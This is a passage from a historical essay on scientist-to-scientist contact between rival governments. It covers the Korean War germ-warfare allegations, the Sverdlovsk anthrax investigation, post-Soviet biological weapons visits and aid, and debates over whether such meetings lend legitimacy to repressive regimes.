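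Scientists in several countries objected that insects would have frozen in the Korean winter and that some of the species allegedly used did not carry the diseases they were said to spread. Bill Pirie, a Cambridge colleague who shared Needham's love of China, refused to sign a letter in his defence because he thought the report contained a "lot of nonsense". Other critics had covert help from the British Foreign Office, which briefed journalists, supplied material to Needham's opponents and lobbied the officers of the Royal Society. Its propaganda department wanted the rebuttals to come from outside government, "especially among scientists". The British case was much stronger than the Chinese one, but Britain also wanted to use scientists' authority while hiding its own role.

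### The documents from Moscow

In January 1998 a Japanese newspaper, *Sankei Shimbun*, published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents about the affair. Eleven date from the spring of 1953, just after Stalin's death. In one, a former Soviet adviser in North Korea named Glukhov said that the North Koreans, with Soviet help, had prepared two false areas of infection for the visiting scientists. He described Zhukov-Verezhnikov as an agent of the Soviet security ministry. He added that Soviet advisers had set off explosions near the delegation and sounded false air raid alarms in Pyongyang to frighten its members into leaving. According to the commission's report, air raids interrupted its meetings in Pyongyang. Some of these raids may have been staged.

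On 2 May 1953 the Soviet leadership approved a message telling Mao that the accusations were "fictitious" and that the Soviet leadership had been misled. Weathersby doubts that it had been misled. Documents from the Soviet foreign ministry show senior officials working in 1952 to keep outside medical investigators away from North Korea. When a Soviet diplomat delivered the news in Pyongyang, a North Korean party secretary replied that he and his colleagues had been convinced that "everything was known in Moscow".

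Somebody copied the documents by hand in the Russian presidential archive and typed them up later, so there are no stamps, signatures or archive numbers to examine. Lavrenty Beria, who was then fighting for power, collected the statements to use against a rival, and Soviet security officials had long experience of obtaining false testimony. The documents also appear to conflict on at least one point. The Soviet ambassador seems to have written that the scientists did not come to North Korea, although they spent four days in Pyongyang.

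Weathersby nevertheless considers the documents genuine, partly because their contents fit together in ways that would have been extremely hard to forge. The Soviet leaders also behaved as though they believed them, dropping a worldwide campaign at the risk of offending Mao. By the Soviet ambassador's account, Mao did not insist that the charge was true, but blamed reports from commanders in the field and promised to look into it again.

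Later evidence is harder to dismiss. In 2010 a Russian archive published a telegram that Mao sent to Stalin on 24 June 1952, the day after the commission first met. He asked for four more Soviet specialists to help prepare the commission's report. This badly damages the commission's claim to independence, but it doesn't prove that the charge was false, since a government that believed it might also have wanted expert help. In 2013 a Chinese journal published a memoir by Wu Zhili, who had directed the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea. Wu called the affair a "false alarm". According to Leitenberg's summary of the memoir, Wu's staff found no plague, cholera or victims of an attack all year, and one of his assistants made a five-day journey to fetch plague cultures so that there would be something to show.

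Some people still defend the charge. In 1998 the historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman assembled a circumstantial case from American weapons research and Chinese health records, but acknowledged finding no direct evidence in American archives. A Chinese military historian, Qu Aiguo, objected in 2008 that the 1998 documents were copies and had come out of a power struggle. The essay *On the Biological Warfare "Hoax" Thesis* emphasizes that they were reportedly smuggled out of the archive. These are reasonable objections to the documents, but they don't explain Wu's memoir, or why the United States would have attacked people in 1952 when, according to Leitenberg, the only biological weapon it had produced was for use against wheat. The charge was almost certainly false. It is less clear whether Chinese officers first reported the insects in good faith or somebody planned the deception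 from the start.

Needham defended the report for the rest of his life, but he turned down a chance to have it tested under cross-examination. In 1957 the US government was prosecuting three American journalists, partly for publicising the report, and their lawyers asked the commission's members to testify. Needham refused and persuaded the others to do the same, because he worried that the world might see the proceedings as a trial of the commission's conclusions.

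### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, but secretly kept and expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

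In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic struck Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of the Urals. After reports of it reached the Western press in 1980, Soviet journals published articles attributing it to contaminated meat. American agencies believed that people had inhaled anthrax spores from a military microbiology facility in the city. If the agencies were right, the outbreak was strong evidence that Moscow was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

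Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had written about missile defence for Pugwash in 1963, wanted to investigate the outbreak on site. In June 1986 he asked Martin Kaplan, the secretary-general of Pugwash, to renew his request to Soviet officials. Kaplan passed it to Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet disarmament ambassador in Geneva. In late August Meselson flew to Moscow, where he spent three days questioning four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak, including Peter Burgasov, a deputy minister of health.

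The physicians gave Meselson a detailed story, which he recorded in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986). They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. They said that fodder had been short and that a processing plant south-east of the city had made 29 tons of animal feed from slaughterhouse waste without sterilising it properly. By their account, farmers bought the feed in the last week of March, their animals fell ill, and some farmers illegally sold the meat. The physicians said that laboratories had found the same strain of anthrax in the feed, the meat and the patients, and that all 64 of the dead had eaten infected meat.

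This account was plausible, and it came with documents. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and contaminated feed had caused outbreaks elsewhere. Meselson received original leaflets, the earliest dated 14 April 1979, that warned people not to buy uninspected meat, and an internal report that Burgasov had signed that May. One of the physicians showed him fourteen autopsy photographs and said that the victims' lungs were undamaged, which would have ruled out inhalation. Foreigners had also been in the city, which seemed inconsistent with a military disaster. One was an American exchange scientist who arrived with his family in the middle of the outbreak.

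At least some of these papers were authentic. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* reports that health workers really had searched for bad meat. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, said he could tell from the timing and location of the cases that the source was airborne, and called the meat story "utter nonsense". He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat, which left real evidence for a false explanation.

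Meselson's notes also contained facts that did not fit the story well. No two patients came from the same household, although families share their meals. About 30 per cent of the patients worked at one ceramics factory. The physicians attributed this to an infected carcass delivered to the factory, but the carcass had arrived on 8 April, four days after the first patients reached hospital. Meselson put question marks beside several claims. When the physicians told him that about 70 per cent of the patients lived in the southern half of the city, he wondered whether the figure referred to where they lived or where they had been treated.

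### Kaplan's letter and the American tour

On 23 September 1986, Kaplan (1986) wrote to Meselson that Vladimir Pavlichenko, the KGB man from the first Pugwash conference, had visited him that morning in Geneva. Pavlichenko was there for arms negotiations. He stressed that he and General Nikolai Chervov, head of a department of the Soviet General Staff, had arranged Meselson's trip through separate contacts high in the Soviet government, and he insisted that Issraelyan had played no part. Pavlichenko said he and Chervov had also supported a visit to Sverdlovsk, but they apparently wanted to proceed by stages. He asked for Meselson's report on the Moscow talks, and Kaplan gave him a copy. Meselson's drafts from that month carried a request not to copy or circulate them.

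The letter is good evidence that Meselson's hosts in the health ministry did not act alone. Pavlichenko may have exaggerated his importance, and the letter doesn't show whether he or Chervov knew what had caused the outbreak. Either way, within a month of the briefing, the men who claimed to have arranged it could read what Meselson had understood and what he still questioned.

Meselson returned to Moscow in January 1988 and invited the physicians to the United States. On 15 February, Kaplan, the secretary-general of Pugwash, asked Chervov, a Soviet general, to help them apply for visas quickly (Pugwash, 1988). He wrote that they would lecture on the outbreak "as a natural occurrence", and that this "would go far in neutralizing" the accusation that an accident at a weapons plant had caused it. Kaplan may have chosen these words to appeal to a general, but he was promising a political benefit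 from a scientific discussion that had not yet taken place.

Two of the physicians toured the United States that April, giving presentations and meeting private and government specialists. Meselson and three of the Americans who took part in the meetings later recalled thinking that the visitors had made "a plausible case", but that it needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of cases. American agencies still maintained that the spores had come from the military facility. Much of their evidence was secret, so outside scientists could not easily judge it. A memorandum from September 1986, *Discussion with Dr. Matthew Messelsen, Harvard University* (1986), records the simpler objection that Meselson had heard the story only in Moscow and had never been to Sverdlovsk.

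Needham and Meselson both relied on evidence their hosts had selected. Neither could inspect the places that mattered or collect his own samples. Needham also trusted his Chinese colleagues, and Meselson trusted Pugwash and physicians who had treated the victims. Both men then became trusted intermediaries themselves. In 1952 British newspaper readers were asked to take the word of a Fellow of the Royal Society rather than that of the Chinese health ministry. In 1988 American doctors heard the Soviet account as guests at meetings that a respected Harvard biologist had arranged. A claim can gain false legitimacy this way even if only the people who supplied the evidence lie.

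Needham certified that a war crime had taken place and resisted further scrutiny. Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible and helped spread it, but he kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk.

### The map of the victims

From 1990, Russian newspapers interviewed Sverdlovsk physicians who doubted the official story, although officers at the military facility said they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no leak. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his own committee on biological disarmament later expressed doubt.

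Meselson's team arrived in June 1992, thirteen years after he had begun asking, according to Brickley's *Matthew Meselson*. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the investigators reconstructed them by comparing a list of 68 dead, which the government had used to compensate families, with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and surviving hospital lists. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with survivors and with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, asking where each patient had been in the days before falling ill.

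The team published its results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The researchers had enough information to map 66 patients by their probable daytime location in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

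Five men who lived and worked elsewhere in the city helped the team date the exposure to Monday 2 April. They had attended reserve training in the strip, at an army base next to the facility. The course began that Monday and the men went home every evening, so they must have been exposed during the day that week. The first patient whose illness the team could date fell ill on 4 April. From 2 to 4 April, airport weather records showed wind blowing along the strip only on the 2nd. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the reports showed wind from that direction.

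The map also explained facts that had seemed to support the meat story. Sick animals south of the city had looked like the source of the human disease, but the same wind could have carried spores to both people and animals. If the meat story were true, animals would have fallen ill first, yet the earliest animal deaths for which the team found a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, the day after the first recorded human case. The epidemic had lasted six weeks, which might suggest repeated batches of bad meat, but one of the reservists fell ill only on 27 April, more than three weeks after his training began. Russian pathologists who had carried out the autopsies in 1979 published findings showing that the victims had inhaled the spores, which contradicted what Meselson had heard about the photographs.

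Even without advanced equipment, a list of patients' home and work addresses would have been enough to cast serious doubt on the meat story in 1986. The physicians had told Meselson how many patients came from each half of the city, but those numbers fitted either infected meat or an airborne cloud. Only precise locations could distinguish the two, because a cloud exposes people wherever they happen to be, while people take infected meat home to their families.

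The Pugwash channel therefore helped the Soviet Union defend a false story for several years while the weapons programme it concealed went on. It probably did not deceive the American agencies, whose view of the outbreak stayed the same. The truth came out partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed and local doctors and journalists were already contradicting the official account. Meselson's persistence also helped. His team could start work within months of the collapse partly because he had spent years pursuing the question and already knew some of the people involved. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four physicians who had briefed him in Moscow in 1986, co-wrote the 1994 paper.

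## What happened when rivals worked in each other's biological laboratories?

Meselson waited years to see Sverdlovsk, but American and British officials entered other parts of the Soviet biological weapons programme in January 1991. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector from Biopreparat, had told them where to look. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher had confronted Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account, and Gorbachev had invited a joint team to visit some of Biopreparat's institutes.

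The microbiologist David Kelly took part in all of these visits and the ones that followed, and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Long negotiations over the terms gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials promptly contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said some suspicious milling machines were for grinding salt.

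That December a Soviet team toured four American sites. It saw derelict equipment from the weapons programme that the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that the Americans had merely mothballed it.

### The Trilateral Statement

In September 1992 officials from Russia, the United States and Britain met in Moscow and issued a joint statement. In the text that FAS published, Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. It also agreed to let the other two countries visit any non-military biological site at any time. For military sites, the three governments only created a working group to discuss reciprocal visits, which were to include "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel" and recording.

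A US official quoted by FAS said that the United States would accept Russian visits to American civilian laboratories only if the first American visits in Russia went well.

Russia also promised to invite independent scientists to investigate doubtful cases. That November a commission of senior Russian academics examined Pasechnik's old institute and concluded that it was doing nothing improper. According to Kelly, the academics mostly watched while the American and British observers asked the questions, and the observers left frustrated.

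American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, dates a minister later gave to the UK Parliament. They had been to only one of the sites, Obolensk, before. The agreement counted visits by site, so the Russians and the visitors argued about where each site ended. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other suspect organisations shared the grounds, and the Russians offered to open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up a different site. Even so, the teams found signs of a weapons programme after 1975, when the convention came into force, at three of the four sites. These signs included production capacity in hardened buildings.

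Russia shrewdly chose plants owned by the drug company Pfizer for two of its return visits. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer commercially. But the company's anger spread through the American drug industry, and he believed it contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

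The process stalled over the military laboratories. In 1994 the negotiators drew up rules that limited visits to two days and let the host define the site narrowly. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their past weapons programmes, but the account Russia gave that October fell well short of what they expected. The three governments also could not agree about sites in other countries. Western leaders had other business with Moscow that looked more likely to succeed, and in April 1996 the Russian foreign minister sent a last letter that Washington never answered.

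The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places the teams saw, and they encouraged President Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. They did not establish whether Russia had stopped breaking it. Kelly's account suggests that visits alone would have achieved much less. The teams relied on defectors and satellite pictures to judge what their hosts told them, help that Meselson did not have in Moscow in 1986. A second defector, who had helped to receive the teams in 1991, later confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived them.

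### Paying the weapons scientists

Funding gave rivals a second kind of access. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to give former weapons scientists civilian research to do. Western governments reasonably feared that these scientists would otherwise sell their skills to countries such as Iran. When American congressional auditors visited six institutes in December 1999 for GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), many senior scientists said they earned $40 to $80 a month. The budget at Obolensk had fallen from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million.

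The US National Academy of Sciences helped develop the first eight Pentagon-funded pilot projects, at Obolensk and at Vector, the virus institute in Koltsovo. The Pentagon's later projects included studies of poxviruses and plague, and it also paid for fences, locks and safer laboratories. The Pentagon had committed $71.2 million by 2011, according to the National Academies. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Biological Threat Reduction Engagement with the Russian Federation, 1996-2013* (2022) gives a total of more than $100 million and about 400 scientists. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013), written by a committee of American and Russian scientists, puts all biological cooperation since the mid-1990s at over $1 billion, including health programmes and Russia's contribution.

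This gave the United States a kind of access that the official inspectors never had. By 1999 it had spent about $20 million on projects employing some 2,200 people from the old programme, about 745 of them senior weapons scientists. In return, it had some access to more than 30 of roughly 50 non-military institutes. Collaborators came back repeatedly, and auditors checked the accounts. In January 2000 the Pentagon told Congress that it had "high confidence" that Vector and Obolensk were not doing offensive work at the time.

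Kelly was less impressed, writing that such programmes had rarely revealed anything about the past or provided convincing proof that Russia was now complying. The two views are compatible, since a visiting collaborator can learn a lot about one institute and nothing about another. Russia's Ministry of Defence still ran at least four biological institutes and let no Americans into any.

GAO also pointed out that the aid might help preserve the weapons capability it was meant to reduce, because it kept skilled teams together and American grants to some institutes freed Russian money for the closed ones. The ISTC paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, which made it harder for an institute to divert the money. American officials acknowledged that no safeguard could stop a scientist from later taking his skills to a military laboratory, but they judged that leaving the scientists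 unpaid was more dangerous.

The evidence that the programmes reduced proliferation is encouraging but thin. Officials told the auditors they had classified evidence that the aid had discouraged at least 15 institutes from working with countries such as Iran. Staff at three institutes said they had turned down questionable research offers because of the pledge they had signed to get American money, though they were speaking to their funders' auditors.

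The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* provides more independent evidence from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. The half who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while past weapons work made no difference. But scientists who win foreign grants may differ from those who don't, and the survey measured what respondents said they would consider, not what they did.

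Some of the money also went to scientists it was not meant for. Digges (2008) reported that congressional auditors had found that a separate US Energy Department programme often paid scientists too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, judged the overall results of such programmes poor, but credited them with giving some weapons scientists an income in the early 1990s, when they needed it most.

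Russia withheld some of what it had promised despite the cooperation. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was committed to its arms control obligations. One reason was Moscow's refusal to share an altered strain of anthrax that it had long promised the United States, according to Fox News' *Russia Rankled About U.S. Disarmament Stall*. New funding for threat reduction legally required that certification, so the refusal helped hold up the cooperation itself. The Arms Control Association reported that the administration asked Congress for permission to waive the requirement.

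In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the ISTC, which later moved to Kazakhstan. The Pentagon's biological work in Russia ended in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea.

### How the aid became an accusation

The United States had meanwhile given the same kind of aid to other former Soviet republics. It paid for a public health laboratory near Tbilisi in Georgia, now called the Lugar Center, and in 2005 it signed an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry to keep dangerous pathogens and expertise out of the wrong hands. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces how Russian officials and sympathetic websites portrayed these projects as a ring of American weapons laboratories around Russia. The campaign probably began in Georgia in 2008 and reached Ukraine by 2013. Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect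 the Lugar Center and published the results in 2018, but the accusations continued.

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia presented a dossier that grew to more than 300 pages. It said that many of the documents were secret papers from captured laboratories, but many had been available for years on the websites of the American embassy in Kyiv and a science centre that funded the work. Because the Pentagon programme was open, Russia could quote contracts, sums and company names, but its claim of secrecy was easy to refute. Russia had been accepting money from the programme less than ten years earlier.

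In June 2022 Russia demanded a formal consultation under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, only the second in the treaty's history. The members met privately in Geneva that September. Russia's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) opened by citing the 2005 agreement as the legal basis for the American projects. Russian delegates also complained about an American patent, a Turkish drone and the microbe collections in Ukrainian laboratories.

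Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, reviewed the statements of the 90 states that attended the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022). Only Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine had broken the convention. Eight states, including China, said questions remained unanswered, 42 rejected the allegations, 12 supported the procedure without taking sides, and 25 said nothing in public. The meeting's final report recorded that the members had reached no consensus on the outcome.

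Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. In November, two of the fifteen members voted for it, three voted against, and ten abstained. Though Russia had persuaded few governments, it blocked any mention of the consultation or the vote at the convention's review conference a few weeks later, and the conference ended without a formal review of how the treaty was working. Zanders also notes that Russia kept adding new allegations, so the accused could never finish answering them.

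### Wuhan and Winnipeg

France tried to gain access by helping to build a laboratory. In 2004, after the SARS epidemic, it agreed to help China set up a laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens, modelled on one in Lyon, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. French security officials objected that China might use it for military research. Supporters expected French scientists to work there and see how it was used. The French prime minister attended the opening in 2017, but a 2020 Radio France investigation found that the roughly fifty French researchers who were supposed to follow had never come.

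France had handed over the valuable part first, and it could not take back a finished building. The ISTC, by contrast, could stop paying for a project if a Russian institute refused access. The researchers' absence is a well-documented failure of cooperation, but it is not evidence that the laboratory did weapons work or that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from it. Those are separate and disputed allegations.

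In July 2019 Canadian officials escorted Xiangguo Qiu, a prominent Ebola researcher, and her husband, Keding Cheng, out of the government's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg. The government dismissed both in January 2021 and released several hundred pages of documents about them in February 2024. Investigators found that the couple had broken security rules, and that Qiu had shared data without permission and had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Canada's intelligence service assessed that she had deliberately passed knowledge and materials to China to benefit its government. Qiu denied wrongdoing, and no court had tested the assessment when the documents were released.

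In the best-known episode, the Winnipeg laboratory sent samples of Ebola and other viruses to the Wuhan institute in March 2019. Qiu had helped to arrange the shipment, but her managers had approved it. This shows that the laboratory shared dangerous material too freely, rather than theft.

None of these cases could have happened at a conference. Bohr could refuse to answer a question, and he had no samples to hand over. Colleagues who share a laboratory pass on, in the course of their work, the practical know-how that worried the Corson panel, and they may also exchange materials. Joint work also leaves buildings and contracts that an accuser can cite for years. But it lets outsiders see equipment, meet junior staff and return often enough to notice changes. The staff member at Koltsovo who mentioned smallpox would probably not have been in the delegation to a Pugwash meeting.

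### What American and Chinese experts still discuss

American and Chinese scientists have mostly held discussions rather than worked in each other's laboratories. Between 2015 and 2019 the two countries' science academies held workshops on new infections and laboratory safety, attended by specialists from high-security laboratories in both countries. The clearest product of unofficial contact is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, ten principles for responsible research that Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of academies developed together. China had already been promoting a code of conduct at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, so the guidelines suited its diplomacy. They were also sensible advice and contained nothing that could help anyone build a weapon.

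Poor official relations have left less room for more ambitious cooperation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports a State Department finding that China, like Russia, was failing to comply with the ban on biological weapons. China and Russia insinuated something similar about the United States in a joint statement in February 2022. When the United States and China renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous pathogen experiments in China. Experts can still meet under these rules, but the Tianjin principles are voluntary and don't provide for visits, so they give neither government a way to check its suspicions about the other.

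## Does meeting a government's scientists lend that government legitimacy?

Some critics of scientist dialogues argue that eminent foreigners make a repressive government look respectable simply by meeting its scientists, even when nobody gives away a secret or tells a lie.

Andrei Sakharov made part of this case from inside the Soviet Union. He had designed the country's first thermonuclear weapons, but the authorities took him off secret work after he called for intellectual freedom in a 1968 essay, and he became the country's best-known dissident. He wrote to the Pugwash conferences in 1975 and again in 1982, the second time from internal exile in the closed city of Gorky. According to the conference paper *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, he complained in 1982 that Soviet delegates were "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine" and that this made the meetings less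 useful. He wanted Pugwash to hold both superpowers to the same standards and to defend persecuted scientists. The letter did not reach the West until months after the conference ended.

Sakharov did not ask anyone to stop talking to Moscow. Rhéaume (1999), in *Science et droits de l'homme*, a history of Western scientists' support for him, points out that the 1982 letter gave disarmament absolute priority and urged negotiators to persist despite every difficulty. The full argument for staying away goes further than he did, and has four premises:

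1. Scientists who meet a government's scientists show respect for that government.
2. The government uses this show of respect, at home or abroad.
3. Its use harms dissidents or weakens outside pressure on the government.
4. The harm is greater than the benefit of talking.

### What a visitor signals

Scientists can visit colleagues in a country without honouring its government. A March report in Physics Today (1980) described plans for a physics conference in the Moscow home of Viktor Brailovsky, a "refusenik", meaning someone the Soviet authorities would not allow to emigrate. The New York Academy of Sciences was one of the sponsors. Attending a meeting in a refusenik's home would have been hard to mistake for support of the Soviet government.

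How much legitimacy visitors lend a government at an official meeting depends largely on what they do there. If they only attend, the host gets little more than a photograph and a guest list. They may also endorse a policy, for example by signing a statement in favour of a test ban or, more recently, of limits on AI. They help a government most when they vouch for a claim, because people discount what a government says in its own defence but may believe a foreign expert. Meselson did this to some extent when he found the tainted-meat explanation for the Sverdlovsk outbreak plausible.

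Americans who visited the disputed Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1987 also vouched for the Soviet claim that it did not violate the ABM Treaty. Three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists, one of them Cochran of the Kazakhstan seismic project, spent about four hours at the unfinished site. *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that they took about 1,000 photographs and found a shoddy building with no reinforcement against a nuclear blast. They thought the radar was at least two years from completion and unlikely ever to be used for missile defence.

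The visitors also announced that the radar did not yet violate the treaty, because nobody had "deployed" it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman explained in *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* that this was wrong, because the treaty explicitly counted radars under construction. It allowed large early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, and Krasnoyarsk was deep inside the Soviet Union. The delegation's four hours inside the building gave it good evidence about the radar's condition, but that evidence did not support its legal verdict, which depended on the location that satellites had already shown.

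The mistake seems to have done little damage. A State Department spokesman, Charles Redman, said the visit gave no reason to change the American position and warned that Moscow wanted good publicity before the two countries' foreign ministers met the following week. He also called the visit a "small but welcome step" towards openness. The next year the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* that the Soviets had stopped work at Krasnoyarsk, come close to acknowledging a violation and offered to dismantle the radar in exchange for American concessions. Moscow admitted the violation outright in 1989.

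The photographs were more useful than the verdict, because other experts could examine them. Zimmerman noticed corrugated metal that would have blocked radar signals, and cables that appeared to have been cut off. He wondered whether the Soviets were building the radar or taking it apart. Later visits by Cochran's organisation to other secret sites also helped Soviet publicity, but they exposed the Pentagon's habit of exaggerating Soviet threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. Cochran criticised his hosts' secrecy, telling a Soviet reporter that nobody would have needed to visit if Moscow published as much as Washington did.

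### What the host does with it

Soviet-bloc governments tried to benefit from these meetings. In August 1982 Pugwash met in Warsaw, eight months after Poland's government had imposed martial law. The conference issued a declaration on the dangers of nuclear war that carried the names of 97 Nobel laureates. Eight days after it closed, Poland's representative asked the international Committee on Disarmament to circulate the declaration as an official document (Committee on Disarmament, *Letter Dated 8 September 1982 from the Permanent Representative*, 1982). The scientists presumably wanted as many diplomats as possible to read it, but the request also let a government under heavy criticism for repression pass on the laureates' message.

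Even Sakharov could not control how the state used his presence. Soon after his release from exile, he spoke at a forum in Moscow. *Pravda* reported that he had criticised the American missile defence programme, which the Soviet government also opposed. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, Sakharov complained that the Soviet press had left out his main points, including his remarks on linking cuts in nuclear weapons to an agreement on missile defence. Western radio stations had also reported him imprecisely. He responded by publishing his speeches in full, a simple remedy available to any visiting scientist with a foreign publisher.

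### The physicians and the letter of 1973

The premise that such publicity harms dissidents is much harder to establish. Its most public test came in 1985, when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist, and Evgeny Chazov, a Soviet one, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980 and led it together. It had 135,000 members in 41 countries by 1985, according to *Another Nobel Controversy* (Wittner, 2009). Chazov was also a deputy health minister and the personal physician of ageing Soviet leaders. In 1973 he and other Soviet scientists had signed a letter that called Sakharov a "tool for enemy propaganda", according to the Nobel Prize website's page *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*.

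The *Wall Street Journal* called the award "The Nobel Peace Fraud", and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, asked the Nobel committee to take it back. The committee's secretary replied on German television that the only other leader to make such an appeal was Adolf Hitler, who did so in 1935 against a pacifist in a concentration camp. The reply embarrassed Kohl into silence but did not address the complaint about Chazov.

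The Soviet government was delighted with the award. When Sakharov won the prize in 1975, the Soviet media called it a reward for "anti-Sovietism", and the government kept him from going to Oslo. This time the official news agency reported the award promptly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nobel Peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians*. The same newspaper's *Anti-Nuclear Doctors' Group Gets Peace Prize* quotes Chazov describing the group's work as "a medical prescription for a freeze on nuclear testing". The Soviet Union had stopped its own tests two months earlier and wanted the United States to do the same, so Chazov was putting a doctor's authority behind his government's current policy. Many people in the West also wanted a freeze, for their own reasons.

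Lown answered the criticism in his acceptance speech, quoted in IPPNW's *Nobel Peace Prizes*, by saying that physicians were not indifferent to other human rights but that the right to survival came first. This is a good reason to work with Soviet doctors, but a weaker one for sharing the leadership with a man who had signed that letter. The practical case for Chazov was probably stronger. Party conservatives disliked the movement, and Wittner says Chazov's patients in the Soviet leadership protected him from them. A Soviet doctor who had refused to denounce Sakharov would have been a more admirable partner, but could hardly have got permission to run the organisation.

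It isn't clear that the prize harmed Sakharov. Many people demonstrated for him at the award ceremony. Time reported that journalists at a press conference in Oslo were haranguing Chazov about the 1973 letter when a Soviet television reporter collapsed. Lown, Chazov and other doctors resuscitated the man, and Lown then changed the subject by telling the room that they had just seen "a parable of our movement". Without the prize, Chazov, a Soviet deputy minister, would probably not have faced a roomful of Western reporters asking about Sakharov.

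### What the boycotts changed

Sakharov's exile had already led many scientists to try staying away from meetings. He had criticised the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 22 January 1980, Moscow police stopped the car taking him to work and KGB officers got in, according to *The Exile of Sakharov* (1980) in the underground journal Khronika tekushchikh sobytii.

The next month the council of the US National Academy of Sciences voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, workshops and new projects with the Soviet Academy for six months. The first event called off was a meeting on lasers in Arizona, planned for 20 Americans and 15 Soviets, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). The council let scientists decide according to their own consciences whether to make individual visits. It extended the suspension until 1985 but exempted talks on arms control, according to the National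 Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004).

Individual scientists pledged to observe a moratorium on official contacts with the Soviet Union, organised by a Berkeley group called Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov, and Shcharansky (SOS). Orlov and Shcharansky were imprisoned dissidents. Rhéaume reports that about 7,900 scientists from 44 countries, including 32 Nobel laureates, had joined by October 1980.

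SOS counted 783 American scientists who made short visits to the Soviet Union in 1979, but only 72 in the first half of 1980. Soviet visitors to the United States fell from 662 to 117. The American government was also cutting official exchanges after the invasion of Afghanistan, so the boycott was not the only reason. The National Research Council blames budget cuts for a longer decline in the academies' own exchange visits, from 167 person-months a year in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s.

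Andrew Sessler, a co-founder of SOS, tried to measure the boycott's effect on Soviet science. He found that citations of 58 major Soviet journals fell by 11 per cent between 1975 and 1981, while citations of journals from the rest of the world rose by 12 per cent. But he listed several other possible causes of the fall, such as a shift towards secret military research and ethnic discrimination in Soviet universities. The boycott also became large only in 1980, so it can't have had much influence on citations in 1981.

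The boycotters mainly wanted the Soviet government to treat dissidents better, and there is less evidence that they achieved this. Rhéaume concludes that Western scientists' protests played a crucial role in Sakharov's release. But Gorbachev let him return to Moscow only in December 1986, nearly seven years after the exile began and after the American academy had resumed its exchanges. Gorbachev was also changing many other policies at the time. Sessler himself said "the Soviets are moving to solve some of these problems themselves", according to The Scientist's *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*.

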